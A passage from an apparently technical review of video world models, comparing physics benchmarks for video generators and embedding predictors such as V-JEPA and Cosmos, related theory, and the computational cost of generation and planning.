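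*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also measures objects directly and leaves out Veo and Sora. It scored six models on 46 aspects of a video. No model got more than 30 points for mechanics and conservation laws, while the best score for following instructions was 96.8. The team set the scale for each physical quantity by hand, so scores for mechanics and for following instructions aren't directly comparable. The ranking of models within a category is more informative than the difference between categories.

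### Videos of robots

Contact matters more to a robot than falling balls do. In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) used five generators to produce 761 videos of robot tasks, such as picking up objects or pouring. Two people labelled each video for five kinds of error: objects that move before the robot touches them, objects that appear or vanish, objects that pass through solid surfaces, robot parts that bend, and rigid objects that change shape.

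RoboProbe detects these errors with geometry and questions to a vision-language model. To find a bent robot part, for example, it tracks points on the part and finds the rotation and shift that best explain their movement. If points on a rigid part 30 centimetres long end up 3 centimetres from where that motion would put them, the score is 0.1. RoboProbe uses the vision-language model for errors that need more judgment. A gripper in front of a cup can hide it without touching it, so the model examines close-up frames to decide whether there was contact.

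Human labellers found objects moving without contact in 19.7 per cent of the videos from Cosmos 3 Nano, the smaller published version of NVIDIA's model, and in 80.5 per cent of those from Wan 2.2 5B. Bent robot parts were common in every model's videos, from 55.6 per cent for HunyuanVideo 1.5 to 91.7 per cent for Cosmos 2.5.

RoboProbe's overall ranking of the five generators matched the ranking from human labels, but its absolute error rates aren't reliable. For each kind of error, it raised a false alarm in an average of 12.2 per cent of real videos, so even a perfect generator would appear to make mistakes. It reported objects passing through surfaces in 29.7 per cent of the Cosmos 3 Nano videos, while people found them in 10.5 per cent. The study left out the leading closed generators, including Veo, Sora and Seedance.

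The prompts in these tests describe an event in words, so the results don't show how well a generator predicts the effect of a particular gripper movement.

### Which measure to trust

Vision-language models are the easiest judges to use, because they can answer questions about any scene. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) breaks the judgment into small questions, such as whether a pillow sinks when a ball lands on it. It asks about the pillow only after the model has confirmed that the ball is there and falls. The resulting scores correlated at 0.48 with people's overall ratings, compared with 0.38 for asking the model directly. But the best judge, GPT-5.5, answered only about 65 per cent of the physics questions correctly. The study included Sora 2 and Veo 3, both of which came out ahead of Wan 2.1, but not Seedance.

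The weakness seems to come partly from which frames the judges see. When Yang and colleagues gave Gemini 4 Argon 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, it correctly identified the video in which an object passed through a surface in 78 per cent of comparisons. This rose to 89 per cent when a geometric check first picked out the suspicious frames. In a five-second video, 16 evenly spaced frames are a third of a second apart, so a brief error can fall between them.

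Direct measurement agrees with people slightly more often than a vision-language model does. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of videos for the same task, their measurement program ordered them as a human rater did in 51.6 per cent of cases. The vision-language model matched the rater in 43.4 per cent, and a second person did in 56.6 per cent. People disagree this often partly because they could also call a pair equal. Human judgment is therefore a weak standard for small differences, and when the program and a person disagree about something like the ratio of height to distance, the program may well be right.

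Measuring a relationship or asking a judge shows whether a video could be real, but only comparing it with a recording shows whether the model predicted what actually happened, which is the purpose of a world model. The most useful test would compare a generated video with recordings of many repetitions of the same event, so that any outcome that occurs in them could count as correct. Physics-IQ has two recordings of each event, which is enough to allow for small variations but not for a cup that might fall either way.

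### Evidence of progress

On the original Physics-IQ test, OpenAI's score rose from 10.0 for the first Sora to 42.8 for Sora 2 in October 2025. Fewer camera cuts may explain some of the gain, but the movements also matched the recordings much better. NVIDIA's models improved as well. In the RoboProbe study, human labelers found objects moving without contact in 43.2 per cent of the videos from Cosmos 2.5 and 19.7 per cent of those from Cosmos 3 Nano. These figures aren't exactly comparable because the newer model made videos for more tasks.

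Newer versions of a video generator are not always better at physics. In Chen and colleagues' text-to-video results, Wan 2.2 followed instructions better than Wan 2.1 (73.1 points against 64.8) but scored lower on mechanics (20.5 against 24.8).

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found signs of improvement with a test that doesn't involve generating videos. It adds the same noise to a real video and to a reversed copy, then compares how well a model removes the noise from each. A larger error means the model treats the video as less likely. Researchers use a similar method to test embedding predictors for surprise at impossible events. Reversing a video of a car on a motorway changes only the direction of time, but reversing a video of a hammer breaking a vase also puts the effect before the cause. A model that has learned about causes should therefore have a lower error on the forward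 version more often for the vase than for the car.

Among 13 open models, larger and newer ones tended to do better, with rank correlations of 0.66 for size and 0.46 for release date, but people did better than all of them. The benefit of size is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that scale helps with familiar material but not outside the training range, because the videos show everyday scenes that are common on the internet.

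A Google DeepMind team makes a broader argument for these models in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). "Zero-shot" means doing a task without training or examples for it. The paper compares a video that works through a visual problem frame by frame to a language model that reasons step by step. Three of its authors helped create Physics-IQ, so at least some researchers see no conflict between poor physics scores and a promising general method.

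A model that can do a new task can't be replaying a whole stored video, and must at least be reusing parts of what it learned. The models that generated a ball and a square moving together did this on a small scale. But internet video contains such an enormous range of demonstrations that it is hard to tell how new a task is to a model trained on it. A model could also solve a new task without having learned a general law of motion.

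*Apple-π* (2026) tests this kind of reasoning in mechanics on models that include Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0 but not Sora 2. The models receive a picture labeled with masses, angles and speeds. They have to copy the numbers, choose and write out the right formula, predict a later state, and generate the motion. The best video model, Seedance 2.0, scored 0.473 out of 1. A version of Wan 2.2 with extra training in visual reasoning scored 0.923 for copying the numbers and 0.001 for the formula. The formula task is a harsh test for a video model, since people can catch balls without writing equations, but the Wan model also scored only 0.201 for the motion itself, a more serious weakness.

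### Laws, examples and coverage

Hansen and Wang attribute hallucination to gaps in the training data. The case-based explanation is compatible with theirs because it describes what a model does when it reaches a gap. Both explanations predict the errors that Kang and colleagues found, but missing data alone doesn't explain why a gap matters so much. A model that had learned to continue motion at constant speed would have generalized from a few speeds to all the others, and widening the gap would not have made its forecasts worse.

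The number of examples a model needs depends on whether it learns the law or imitates examples. Suppose an imitating model can interpolate if it has examples of every combination of seven values of each relevant quantity. It needs seven examples if only speed varies, $7^4 = 2{,}401$ if speed, weight, friction and the angle of the push all vary, and about 282 million if ten quantities vary. Someone who knows the law has to estimate only a few numbers, such as the friction of the table.

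The true requirement probably lies in between, because the models can combine events they learned separately. Contact removes this advantage because each object's movement then depends on the other's. This would explain why contact causes so much trouble in the robot videos, and why Nam and colleagues' predictors, which received exact positions instead of images, failed on new tasks with contact.

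Kang and colleagues tested only video generators, so their experiments can't show whether a model that predicts embeddings would have continued the slow ball correctly. For that model too, the training data would have fit both a general law and a rule that works only at the recorded speeds.

A robot that pushes similar cups across the same table every day may need only a model trained on many similar examples, whether or not that model has learned a physical law. Waymo's simulations of tornadoes and elephants are a harder case, because a model that depends on similar examples is least reliable in such rare situations.

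## Do embedding predictors represent physics better?

Kang and colleagues could measure the speed of a generated ball because their models output pictures. An embedding predictor outputs only lists of numbers, so to test whether it has learned that moving objects keep their speed or that hidden objects still exist, researchers have borrowed a method from psychologists who study infants.

### Measuring surprise

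In a violation-of-expectation experiment, a psychologist might show an infant a ball that rolls behind a screen. When the screen drops, the ball is either there or gone. Infants who look longer when the ball is gone presumably expected it to be there.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a similar test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They used pairs of videos that match except that one contains an impossible event. The computer cuts each video into short, overlapping windows. In each window, the model predicts the later frames from the earlier ones, and its surprise is the size of the error:

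$$S_t = \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction and $y_t$ is what the video contains. For V-JEPA, $y_t$ is the embedding of the later frames. For VideoMAEv2, a similar model that predicts pixels, $y_t$ is the pixels of those frames, rescaled patch by patch. The model passes if its average surprise is higher for the impossible video.

An early version of NVIDIA's Cosmos outputs probabilities for discrete codes $c_1, \dots, c_N$. Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Features*, therefore measured its surprise by perplexity, which rises when the model gave low probabilities to the codes that actually came next:

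$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(c_n \mid c_1, \dots, c_{n-1})\Big)$$

These three kinds of surprise have different units, so comparing a V-JEPA value with a Cosmos value is meaningless. The percentage of pairs that each model gets right is comparable, because the test compares each model only with itself. But the choice of score can still favour one model. A pixel predictor might forecast the ball correctly and still fail because errors in predicting the floor's texture affect its score more than the ball does.

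Embedding predictors that output a single forecast have a different weakness. If a ball can bounce left or right and the forecast lies halfway between the two, the video that scores as least surprising is one in which the ball stops in the middle. Perplexity doesn't have this problem if the model has learned to give the middle almost no probability.

A model can also pass some pairs without having learned any physics. Suppose it keeps no record of hidden objects and always predicts an empty space behind the screen. It will be right when a ball appears there from nowhere, but wrong when a ball rolls behind the screen and vanishes. The IntPhys test includes both cases in sets of four videos, so this model would score 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

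### From IntPhys to IntPhys 2

V-JEPA got 98 per cent of the pairs right on IntPhys, which uses simple simulated objects. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, another simulated test, and 62 per cent on InfLevel, which uses real footage. Garrido and colleagues found that VideoMAEv2 and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. The team couldn't test the language models in quite the same way, so it asked them which video was impossible.

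A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of different videos, repeated many times, still scored above 70 per cent on each property in IntPhys. On the harder task of judging one video at a time, V-JEPA's error rate for vanishing objects was 19 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for people recruited online.

V-JEPA was good at detecting objects that vanish or change shape, but a smaller version did not clearly beat untrained networks on collisions or on objects passing through each other, the events that matter most when a robot pushes a cup. The team suspects that the low frame rate partly contributed, or that such events are rare in the training videos. The main scores are somewhat inflated because the team usually chose the number of input frames that gave the best result for each property. V-JEPA still did better than chance with one fixed setting.

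Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned representation is enough for a basic understanding of physics. This seems right for the properties V-JEPA handled well. They don't claim that pixel predictors can't acquire the same understanding, and one pixel predictor trained on different data would be weak evidence for such a claim.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,416 realistic simulated videos. Objects stay hidden for longer, sometimes because the camera turns away and back. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on both tests. The IntPhys 2 column uses 344 videos whose answers Meta keeps private.

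| Model | Output | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Embeddings | 98.3 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Embeddings | 87.2 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | Codes | 85.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 56.1 |
| People | Ratings | – | 92.4 |

V-JEPA 2's lead over VideoMAEv2 on IntPhys 2 is ten videos out of 344, which could easily be chance. Bordes and colleagues think limited memory is one reason for the low scores. V-JEPA typically processes three or four seconds of video at a time, so it can't detect the loss of an object that disappeared from view before that window began.

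These model scores are from 2025, and newer models may do much better. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* accepts new submissions for the 344 videos and uses the same human score of 92.44 per cent as its reference.

### DINO-world and Cosmos

In the old IntPhys column, Cosmos-4B, which generates the future by predicting codes, nearly matches V-JEPA 2 and is far ahead of VideoMAEv2. This weakens the idea that generating the future prevents a model from learning physics. Baldassarre and colleagues found an even better result for Cosmos when they compared it with DINO-world, an embedding predictor. DINO-world uses the frozen DINOv2 encoder and a predictor with 1.1 billion weights, trained on about 66 million web videos.

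| Model | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-world | 91.3 | 76.0 | 63.7 |
| V-JEPA, largest version | 89.4 | 73.0 | 59.9 |
| Cosmos-4B | 99.5 | 60.1 | 44.8 |

The embedding predictors win two of the three tests, but Cosmos wins IntPhys with a nearly perfect score. Bordes and colleagues reported V-JEPA 13 points ahead of Cosmos on IntPhys, while here it is 10 points behind. Both teams worked at Meta and tested models with the same names, so the reversal probably comes from differences in the exact versions or in how they measured surprise. If such details can change the order, a ten-point difference is weak evidence about embeddings and codes in general. Baldassarre and colleagues treat these tests as a sanity check, not a benchmark.

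### Using V-JEPA 2 to choose between generated videos

An embedding predictor can also judge the output of a video generator. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, had a generator produce 16 videos for the same prompt and kept the one that V-JEPA 2 found least surprising. Their score for a video is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}} \big(1 - \cos(\hat{z}_k, z_k)\big)$$

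where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of windows, $\hat{z}_k$ is V-JEPA 2's prediction for the later frames of window $k$, and $z_k$ is their actual embedding. The score is 0 if the two always point in the same direction. Because the computer can work out how each pixel affects the score, it can also use V-JEPA 2 to steer the video while the generator is still removing noise.

The team tested this on Physics-IQ, which compares generated videos with recordings of real events. When continuing a real clip, the generator MAGI-1 scored 55.2 alone, 55.0 with steering, and 60.3 when V-JEPA 2 selected one of 16 videos. Combining steering and selection raised the score to 62.0, so most of the gain came from selection. For Sora 2, which started from a single image, selection raised the score from 42.3 to 46.4.

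Other judges were much less useful. Choosing by the pixel error of VideoMAE, the predecessor of VideoMAEv2, changed MAGI-1's score by −0.5 points and Sora 2's by +0.6. Choosing with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL changed them by −0.8 and +0.2. This is the best evidence so far that an embedding predictor's errors contain information about physics that a pixel predictor's errors lack, but the comparison again includes only one pixel predictor.

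Using V-JEPA 2 to pick a video didn't add any physics, so the generator could already make the better video. Gaps in what the generator has learned therefore can't explain all of the trouble with generated videos. Part of the trouble is that the generator produces a mix of good and bad ones.

However, V-JEPA 2 may partly reward videos in which little changes. Physics-IQ heavily penalises sudden camera cuts, which should also raise V-JEPA 2's prediction error, so some of Sora 2's gain could come from avoiding cuts. *PhysForce* (2026), which uses V-JEPA's error as a reward when training a video generator, argues that the error measures more than smoothness. But its method counts the error only in regions where something relevant changes, and filters out videos that are static or too turbulent. Without such precautions, a generator could get a high reward by showing a still scene.

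People also noticed a small improvement. When they preferred one of two MAGI-1 videos for its physics, they picked the one made with V-JEPA 2's help 55 per cent of the time. In a separate test with text prompts, using V-JEPA 2 to choose videos raised the share of MAGI-1 videos that passed an automatic physics check from 25.0 to 32.8 per cent. The share that followed the prompt fell from 54.4 to 45.3 per cent, because V-JEPA 2 never receives the prompt. Choosing among 16 videos takes 16 times as much computation as making one, and also steering them takes about 80 times as much. Yuan and colleagues say V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction, the hidden quantities in the cup example, only to a limited extent.

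### When theory favours embeddings

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) gave an early explanation of why reconstruction might miss useful features. A network trained to reconstruct images first learns the patterns that account for most of the variation between pixels. The patterns that help to recognise objects mostly account for little of this variation, so the network learns them last.

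Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) turned this into theorems for linear models in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*. In their setting, a reconstruction model has to restore each training picture from a randomly changed version, while a joint-embedding model has to give two such versions of the same picture similar embeddings.

The simplest case is an encoder with room for just one number. Suppose that a useful feature has variance $s$ across the pictures and an irrelevant one has variance $v$. The random changes add variance $\theta$ to the useful feature and $\alpha^2 v$ to the irrelevant one. With unlimited data, the conditions in the theorems reduce to these, under which each model keeps the useful feature:

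$$\text{joint embedding: } \frac{s}{s+\theta} > \frac{1}{1+\alpha^2}, \qquad \text{reconstruction: } s \cdot \frac{s}{s+\theta} > v \cdot \frac{1}{1+\alpha^2}$$

Each fraction is the share of a feature's variance that survives the random changes. Joint embedding keeps the feature with the larger share. Reconstruction keeps the feature with the larger product of share and variance, so it can keep an irrelevant high-variance feature over a relevant one.

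If $s = 1$ and $\theta = 0.5$, two thirds of the useful feature's variance survives. When $\alpha = 1$, half of the irrelevant feature's variance survives, so joint embedding keeps the useful feature. Reconstruction favors the feature with more surviving variance in absolute terms, so with $v = 4$ it keeps the irrelevant one, which has 2 against 0.67. If the random changes never affect the irrelevant feature, $\alpha$ is 0 and all of its variance survives. Joint embedding then keeps the irrelevant feature however small $v$ is, while reconstruction with $v = 0.5$ keeps the useful one, because 0.67 is more than 0.5.

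So neither method is better in general. In this simple case, joint embedding depends less on well-chosen changes exactly when the irrelevant feature varies more than the useful one. With either method, more data can't make up for badly chosen changes.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on pictures with added noise, blur or coarse pixels. As the damage increased from mild to severe, object-recognition accuracy fell by an average of 25 per cent for MAE, which reconstructs pictures, and by 10 to 12 per cent for the joint-embedding methods DINO and BYOL. These networks learned from still pictures, so the experiment doesn't test predictions of the future.

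*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* deals with planning directly. For each action, it considers a table of how often one observation follows another. A model whose latent has $k$ numbers can capture only the $k$ strongest patterns in this table, whose strengths are $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ in descending order. For a plan of $T$ steps, the theory's results give a limit of roughly this form:

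$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2cT\sqrt{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon_n(k)}$$

The regret is how much less likely the plan is to reach the goal than the best possible plan, and $c$ is a constant. The sum contains the patterns that don't fit into the latent. The term $\epsilon_n(k)$ is the error from having only $n$ training examples, and it typically grows with $k$. A larger latent loses less information but needs more data. The paper treats predicting whole observations as the extreme case, which loses no information but needs the most data.

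This explains why a small embedding might be better but doesn't prove that it is, because a higher upper limit on regret doesn't imply higher regret. For plans of more than one step, the theorem also assumes that each action has exactly one possible result, which excludes the unpredictable leaves and ripples in LeCun's argument. The paper's experiment with a noisy moving point supports that part of the argument instead.

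### Features that hardly change

The case of $\alpha = 0$ closely resembles video, where two successive frames are like two changed versions of one picture. The carpet is the irrelevant feature that never changes, and a JEPA can encode it while ignoring the cup.

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested JEPAs on videos of a moving dot. They encoded the dot's position when the background changed at random in every frame, but failed to encode it when each video had its own fixed background. A model trained by reconstruction encoded it in both cases unless the background was very bright. The paper warns that a JEPA trained on dashcam videos might encode the clouds and neglect the traffic.

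The problem appears in more than one design. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) reports it in two architectures with contrastive losses, on both simulated and experimental data, and traces it to the training objective. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) cites a JEPA trained on the game Pong that encoded the score, which rarely changes, and suppressed the ball.

Levy and colleagues also offer the most complete explanation. Let $Y_t(S)$ be the values of a set of features $S$ at time $t$. They prove that an ideally trained JEPA encodes the set

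$$S^* = \arg\max_{S}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

among the sets that exactly fill its latent. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much the present values reveal about the next ones. Because this compares whole sets, a JEPA can keep an unpredictable feature that helps to predict something else. Suppose a traffic light turns red or green at random in every step, and a cyclist rides in the next step only if the light was green. Neither feature predicts its own future, but together they provide 1 bit, because the light reveals what the cyclist will do. This partly answers the worry that a JEPA must discard whatever it can't predict, such as whether the car ahead will brake.

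It doesn't remove the preference for static features, though. The light and the cyclist take up 2 bits of the latent and provide 1 bit of mutual information. A fixed pattern on the wall with four equally likely versions also takes up 2 bits but provides 2 bits of mutual information. If the latent has room for only 2 bits, the JEPA will encode the pattern.

*H-JEPA* (2026) argues for making the model infer the action from successive embeddings, which also helped Strohm and colleagues' robot. But a model trained only to infer actions encodes what the agent controls and can miss everything else that moves, as the 2022 paper found in a version with three dots.

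### Recognising an impossible event and predicting the right one

A model can detect most violations even if its forecasts are poor. Suppose a ball moves 10 pixels per frame and is hidden for five frames, so it should reappear 50 pixels further on. A model that underestimates the ball's speed by 30 per cent predicts 35 pixels, an error of 15. If the ball in the impossible video reappears after 200 pixels, the error is 165. The model easily passes the test, but a robot that used its forecast to catch the ball would miss.

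Baldassarre and colleagues also tested forecasts. They trained a linear layer to outline objects from the embeddings of present frames, then applied it to predicted embeddings. For Cosmos, they generated the future frame and embedded it with DINOv2. On a varied set of real videos, the layer scored 52.8 out of 100 on the present frame with DINOv2's embeddings. For forecasts half a second ahead, DINO-world scored 47.0 and the better Cosmos model 40.7. Reusing the last frame as the forecast scored 42.1.

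The largest V-JEPA scored only 4.6 on the same forecasts, down from 28.0 on the present frame, although it had recognised 89 per cent of the impossible videos in IntPhys. Its designers built the predictor to train the encoder, not to make accurate forecasts, so the low score is not very surprising. Still, it shows that testing whether a model recognises violations can't replace testing its predictions.

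The comparison between DINO-world and Cosmos is fairer, but it still favors DINO-world. Cosmos generates one possible future, while DINO-world outputs something closer to an average, which usually scores better when the future is uncertain. In another experiment, DINO-world's score fell from 46.8 to 1.5 when it predicted codes from Stable Diffusion 3.5's image tokenizer instead of DINOv2 embeddings. The drop may have little to do with prediction, because a linear layer has trouble finding objects in such codes even when they are correct.

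A better experiment would train two models on Kang and colleagues' videos of moving balls, with the middle speeds left out. Both models would use the same amount of computation and the same kind of predictor, but one would generate codes and the other embeddings. For each model, a small nonlinear network would learn to read the ball's position from the latents of real frames. Applying these networks to the models' forecasts would show which model predicts motion at the missing speeds more accurately.

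The same models could then be tested on smaller violations, in which the ball reappears 5, 10 or 20 pixels from where it should. The smallest displacement that a model reliably detects would show how precise its predictions are. If the embedding model did better on both tests, that would be good evidence that it represents motion better. If it did better only at detecting large violations, it would be useful for filtering videos but not necessarily for planning.

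## What detailed prediction costs in computation

Even a precise model is no help to a planner if each forecast takes minutes. Ten seconds of colour video at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second contain

$$1280 \times 720 \times 3 \times 24 \times 10 \approx 664 \text{ million numbers}$$

A tokenizer removes most of these numbers before the predictor runs. In Hansen and Wang's model, it compresses a frame from 150,528 numbers to a code of 4,096 numbers. Wan 2.1 encodes four frames together, and its code for the ten-second video would have about 14 million numbers. The network would process this code as roughly 220,000 tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels in four successive frames.

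### How the cost grows with length

Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, counted the arithmetic operations in the smaller version of Wan 2.1. For $\ell$ tokens, the main terms for each layer of the network add up to about

$$29\,\ell w^2 + 4\,\ell^2 w$$

where $w = 2{,}048$ is how many numbers the network uses internally for each token. The term with $\ell^2$ comes from attention, in which every token draws on every other. It becomes the larger of the two after about half a second of video at this resolution, so long clips cost disproportionately more. Ten seconds take 51 times as much work as one second.

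All this computation is for a single pass through the network, which removes only part of the noise. By default, Wan 2.1 takes 50 denoising steps with two passes each, one with the text prompt and one without it. The difference between their outputs helps the model follow the prompt. Delavande and colleagues found that generating 81 frames on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), took 410 seconds and about 90 watt-hours. Their formula gives nearly the same time if the GPU reaches 46 per cent of its peak speed, the value they fitted to their measurements. For the 240 frames of the ten-second video, it gives about 50 minutes.

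### One planning decision

Planning requires many short rollouts rather than one long clip. If a planner tries 800 candidate plans in each of 10 refinement rounds, as V-JEPA 2-AC's did, choosing one action takes 8,000 rollouts. The table shows the number of predictor passes this requires, assuming one rollout per plan, one predicted frame per action and no extra pass for a prompt. It leaves out encoding, decoding and scoring.

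| Predictor | Passes per frame | Plans of one action | Plans of ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, 50 denoising steps | 50 | 400,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Generator, 4 denoising steps | 4 | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| Single pass to the next embedding | 1 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

These ratios compare total computation only if every pass takes the same amount, which requires networks of equal size and equal numbers of tokens. The ratios of running time may differ, because a GPU can process many candidates at once, but the denoising steps, the frames of a rollout and the rounds of refinement must run one after another.

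*CST-WM* (2026) reports measured times for a small diffusion model (154 million weights) that helps a robot follow a person. Its search has 4 rounds, 10 frames per rollout and 20 denoising steps per frame, so the GPU makes 800 passes in sequence, each for 128 candidates. Choosing one action took 267 seconds on a workstation GPU. For trials with a real robot, the team cut the search to 80 passes for 24 candidates and used a faster GPU, reducing the time to 1.4 seconds. The robot continued its last action between decisions. With one pass per frame, the full search would take 40 passes, or about 13 seconds at the workstation GPU's speed.

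If a push can end in several ways, one sample per plan may also be too few. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), which plans with a video model, draws three predicted futures with five denoising steps each, for a total of 15 passes. A predictor that outputs a single embedding avoids this extra computation, but it doesn't represent the alternative outcomes.

### Taking fewer denoising steps

Dreamer 4 needs only four steps per frame because its network learns to take large ones. The network receives the step size $d$ as an input. For the smallest steps, it trains on real data as usual. For larger ones, it learns to do in one step what it would otherwise do in two. Leaving out some scaling, the target direction is

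$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b' + b''), \qquad b' = f_\theta\big(z^{(\tau)}, \tau, \tfrac{d}{2}, c\big), \qquad b'' = f_\theta\big(z^{(\tau)} + \tfrac{d}{2}b',\; \tau + \tfrac{d}{2},\; \tfrac{d}{2},\; c\big)$$

Here $b'$ is the direction of the first half-step, and $b''$ is the direction of the second, which starts where the first ended. Doubling the step size four times reduces 64 steps to 4.

Engineers can also distil a finished generator, the teacher, into a faster student. In distribution matching, a common method, the student's videos must have the same overall statistics as the teacher's, but the student doesn't have to follow the teacher's path from noise to video. Distillation takes little computation compared with the original training. *Adversarial Gradient Forcing for Robust Few-Step Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) used 364 GPU-hours. *AAD-1* (2026), whose student generates video in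 one step, used 64 GPUs for three and a half days, or about 5,400 GPU-hours.

Four sampling steps are often enough. *HorizonFlow* (2026) distilled NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5 into a four-step model that scored higher for visual quality than the original, which needs 70 passes. In *World-T3* (2026), going from 50 steps to 4 lowered a general quality score from 75.2 to 74.5 and slightly reduced consistency over short stretches, but places matched their earlier appearance more closely when the camera returned to them. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024) found that four steps worked as well as 20 or more for a single video game, and suggests this is because the game has a limited range of images and the previous frames strongly constrain the next one.

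Using fewer than four steps is riskier. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) tested a robot model that generates both images and movements. Reducing the image steps from ten to three cut planning time by 59 per cent. Reducing them to two cut it by only 8 percentage points more and increased the errors, especially around the edges of the object and the robot. Errors there matter because planning depends on predicting whether the gripper touches the object. The average effect on a task can still be small. In *Efficient-WAM* (2026), using two steps instead of ten cut the response time from about 430 to 139 milliseconds and lowered the success rate in simulation by only 0.8 percentage points.

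Scores for visual quality can miss a loss of possible outcomes, which matters for planning. A student model could produce excellent videos in which the cup always tips left, even if it tipped each way half the time in its teacher's videos. Detecting this would require generating many futures from the same starting point and comparing how often each outcome occurs with its real frequency.

### Reaching interactive speed

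A model that takes one second to generate 30 frames together runs at 30 frames per second, but its user waits a second to see the effect of a command. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the delay between a new input and the first frame that can show its effect. It tests the models below on one B200, a newer data-centre GPU, at about 480p. VBench scores visual quality and how well a video follows its prompt.

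| Model | Weights (billions) | Generated at once | Delay (seconds) | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 8.3 | Whole clip | 1,556 | 83.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14.3 | Whole clip | 118 | 84.7 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 33.1 | Whole clip | 38 | 84.4 |
| Causal Forcing++ | 1.3 | Four frames | 0.272 | 84.1 |
| FastFrames, small | 1.3 | Four frames | 0.036 | 84.2 |
| FastFrames, large | 14.3 | Four frames | 0.158 | 84.4 |

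The time to generate a whole clip depends heavily on the settings. HunyuanVideo 1.5 took 26 minutes here but about five in *WorldReasonBench* (2026), even on an older GPU.

The small FastFrames model starts from Causal Forcing++, which had already reduced denoising to two steps. Those two steps took only 83 of its 272 milliseconds. The decoder took 147, and an extra pass to update the cache took the other 42. The cache stores intermediate results for past frames so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

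Chou and colleagues replaced the decoder with a small network that computes the pixels from the generator's internal features in one millisecond. A second small network updates the cache in two milliseconds. They also reorganised the calculations on the GPU, which cut each denoising pass from 42 to 16 milliseconds. The output looks as good as before, although each generator needs its own version of the new decoder. The same methods cut the delay in LingBot, whose users steer the camera, from 842 milliseconds on two GPUs to 52 on eight. Chou and colleagues say that long-term consistency and physical plausibility still need work.

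Slow decoders are also a problem on small devices. *Cache-Aware Conv3D Lowering Across Embedded World-Model Decoders* (2026) changed how a small version of Cosmos 3 computes its convolutions, which take up most of the decoder's time. This cut the time to decode 25 frames from 90 seconds to 13, and the total generation time from 181 seconds to 82.

Caching can also save work between denoising steps. *WorldCache* (2026) reuses earlier results in the last steps, where little changes, and cut a 35-step generation from 57 to 25 seconds. The speed-up rose to about threefold with 70 or more steps. A model distilled to four steps has fewer repeated calculations to skip, so the speed-ups from caching and distillation probably don't multiply. *Rolling-WAM* (2026) instead spreads the denoising of future frames over several of the robot's control cycles, with two steps in each. An update takes 215 milliseconds,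 compared with 978 for a model that does all the denoising at once.

Fast generators usually limit how many past frames they use, which keeps the computation per frame constant but loses information from earlier frames. Putting old frames back into the input brings back the quadratic growth in computation, as *Memorize When Needed* (2026) points out. That paper's method uses a small separate memory network instead. *World-T3* compresses the past into a memory of fixed size and runs at 20.6 frames per second at nearly 720p on one B200, but such a memory can't keep every detail of an ever longer past.

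### What training costs

*Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) gives an unusually complete budget for a video generator. One full training run took 4,160 GPU-days, or about $200,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding failed experiments and staff. Much of this went to higher resolution. Two stages each ran for 13,000 training steps on the same number of GPUs, but the stage at 256 pixels took 384 GPU-days and the one at 768 pixels took 1,536. On a larger scale, NVIDIA measured the training speed of *Cosmos 3* on up to 2,048 GPUs, which reached only 23 to 30 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed.

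These budgets don't show how much computation it takes to get the content of a video right. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu et al., September 2026) measured this with a two-by-two-by-two Rubik's Cube. The model receives a picture of the solved cube and a list of nine moves, and generates a video of the cube being turned. The camera shows only three faces, so the model has to keep track of stickers that disappear and return. The frame after a move counts as correct if all 12 visible stickers have the right colour.

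The team measured training in PF-days. One PF-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or about 49 hours on an H100 at half its peak speed. After about 0.1 PF-days of training, a model with 70 million weights got 44.6 per cent of frames right, and one with a billion weights got 0.3 per cent. The larger model reached 83.7 per cent after 3.14 PF-days. Both models generated convincing cubes long before they got the colours right.

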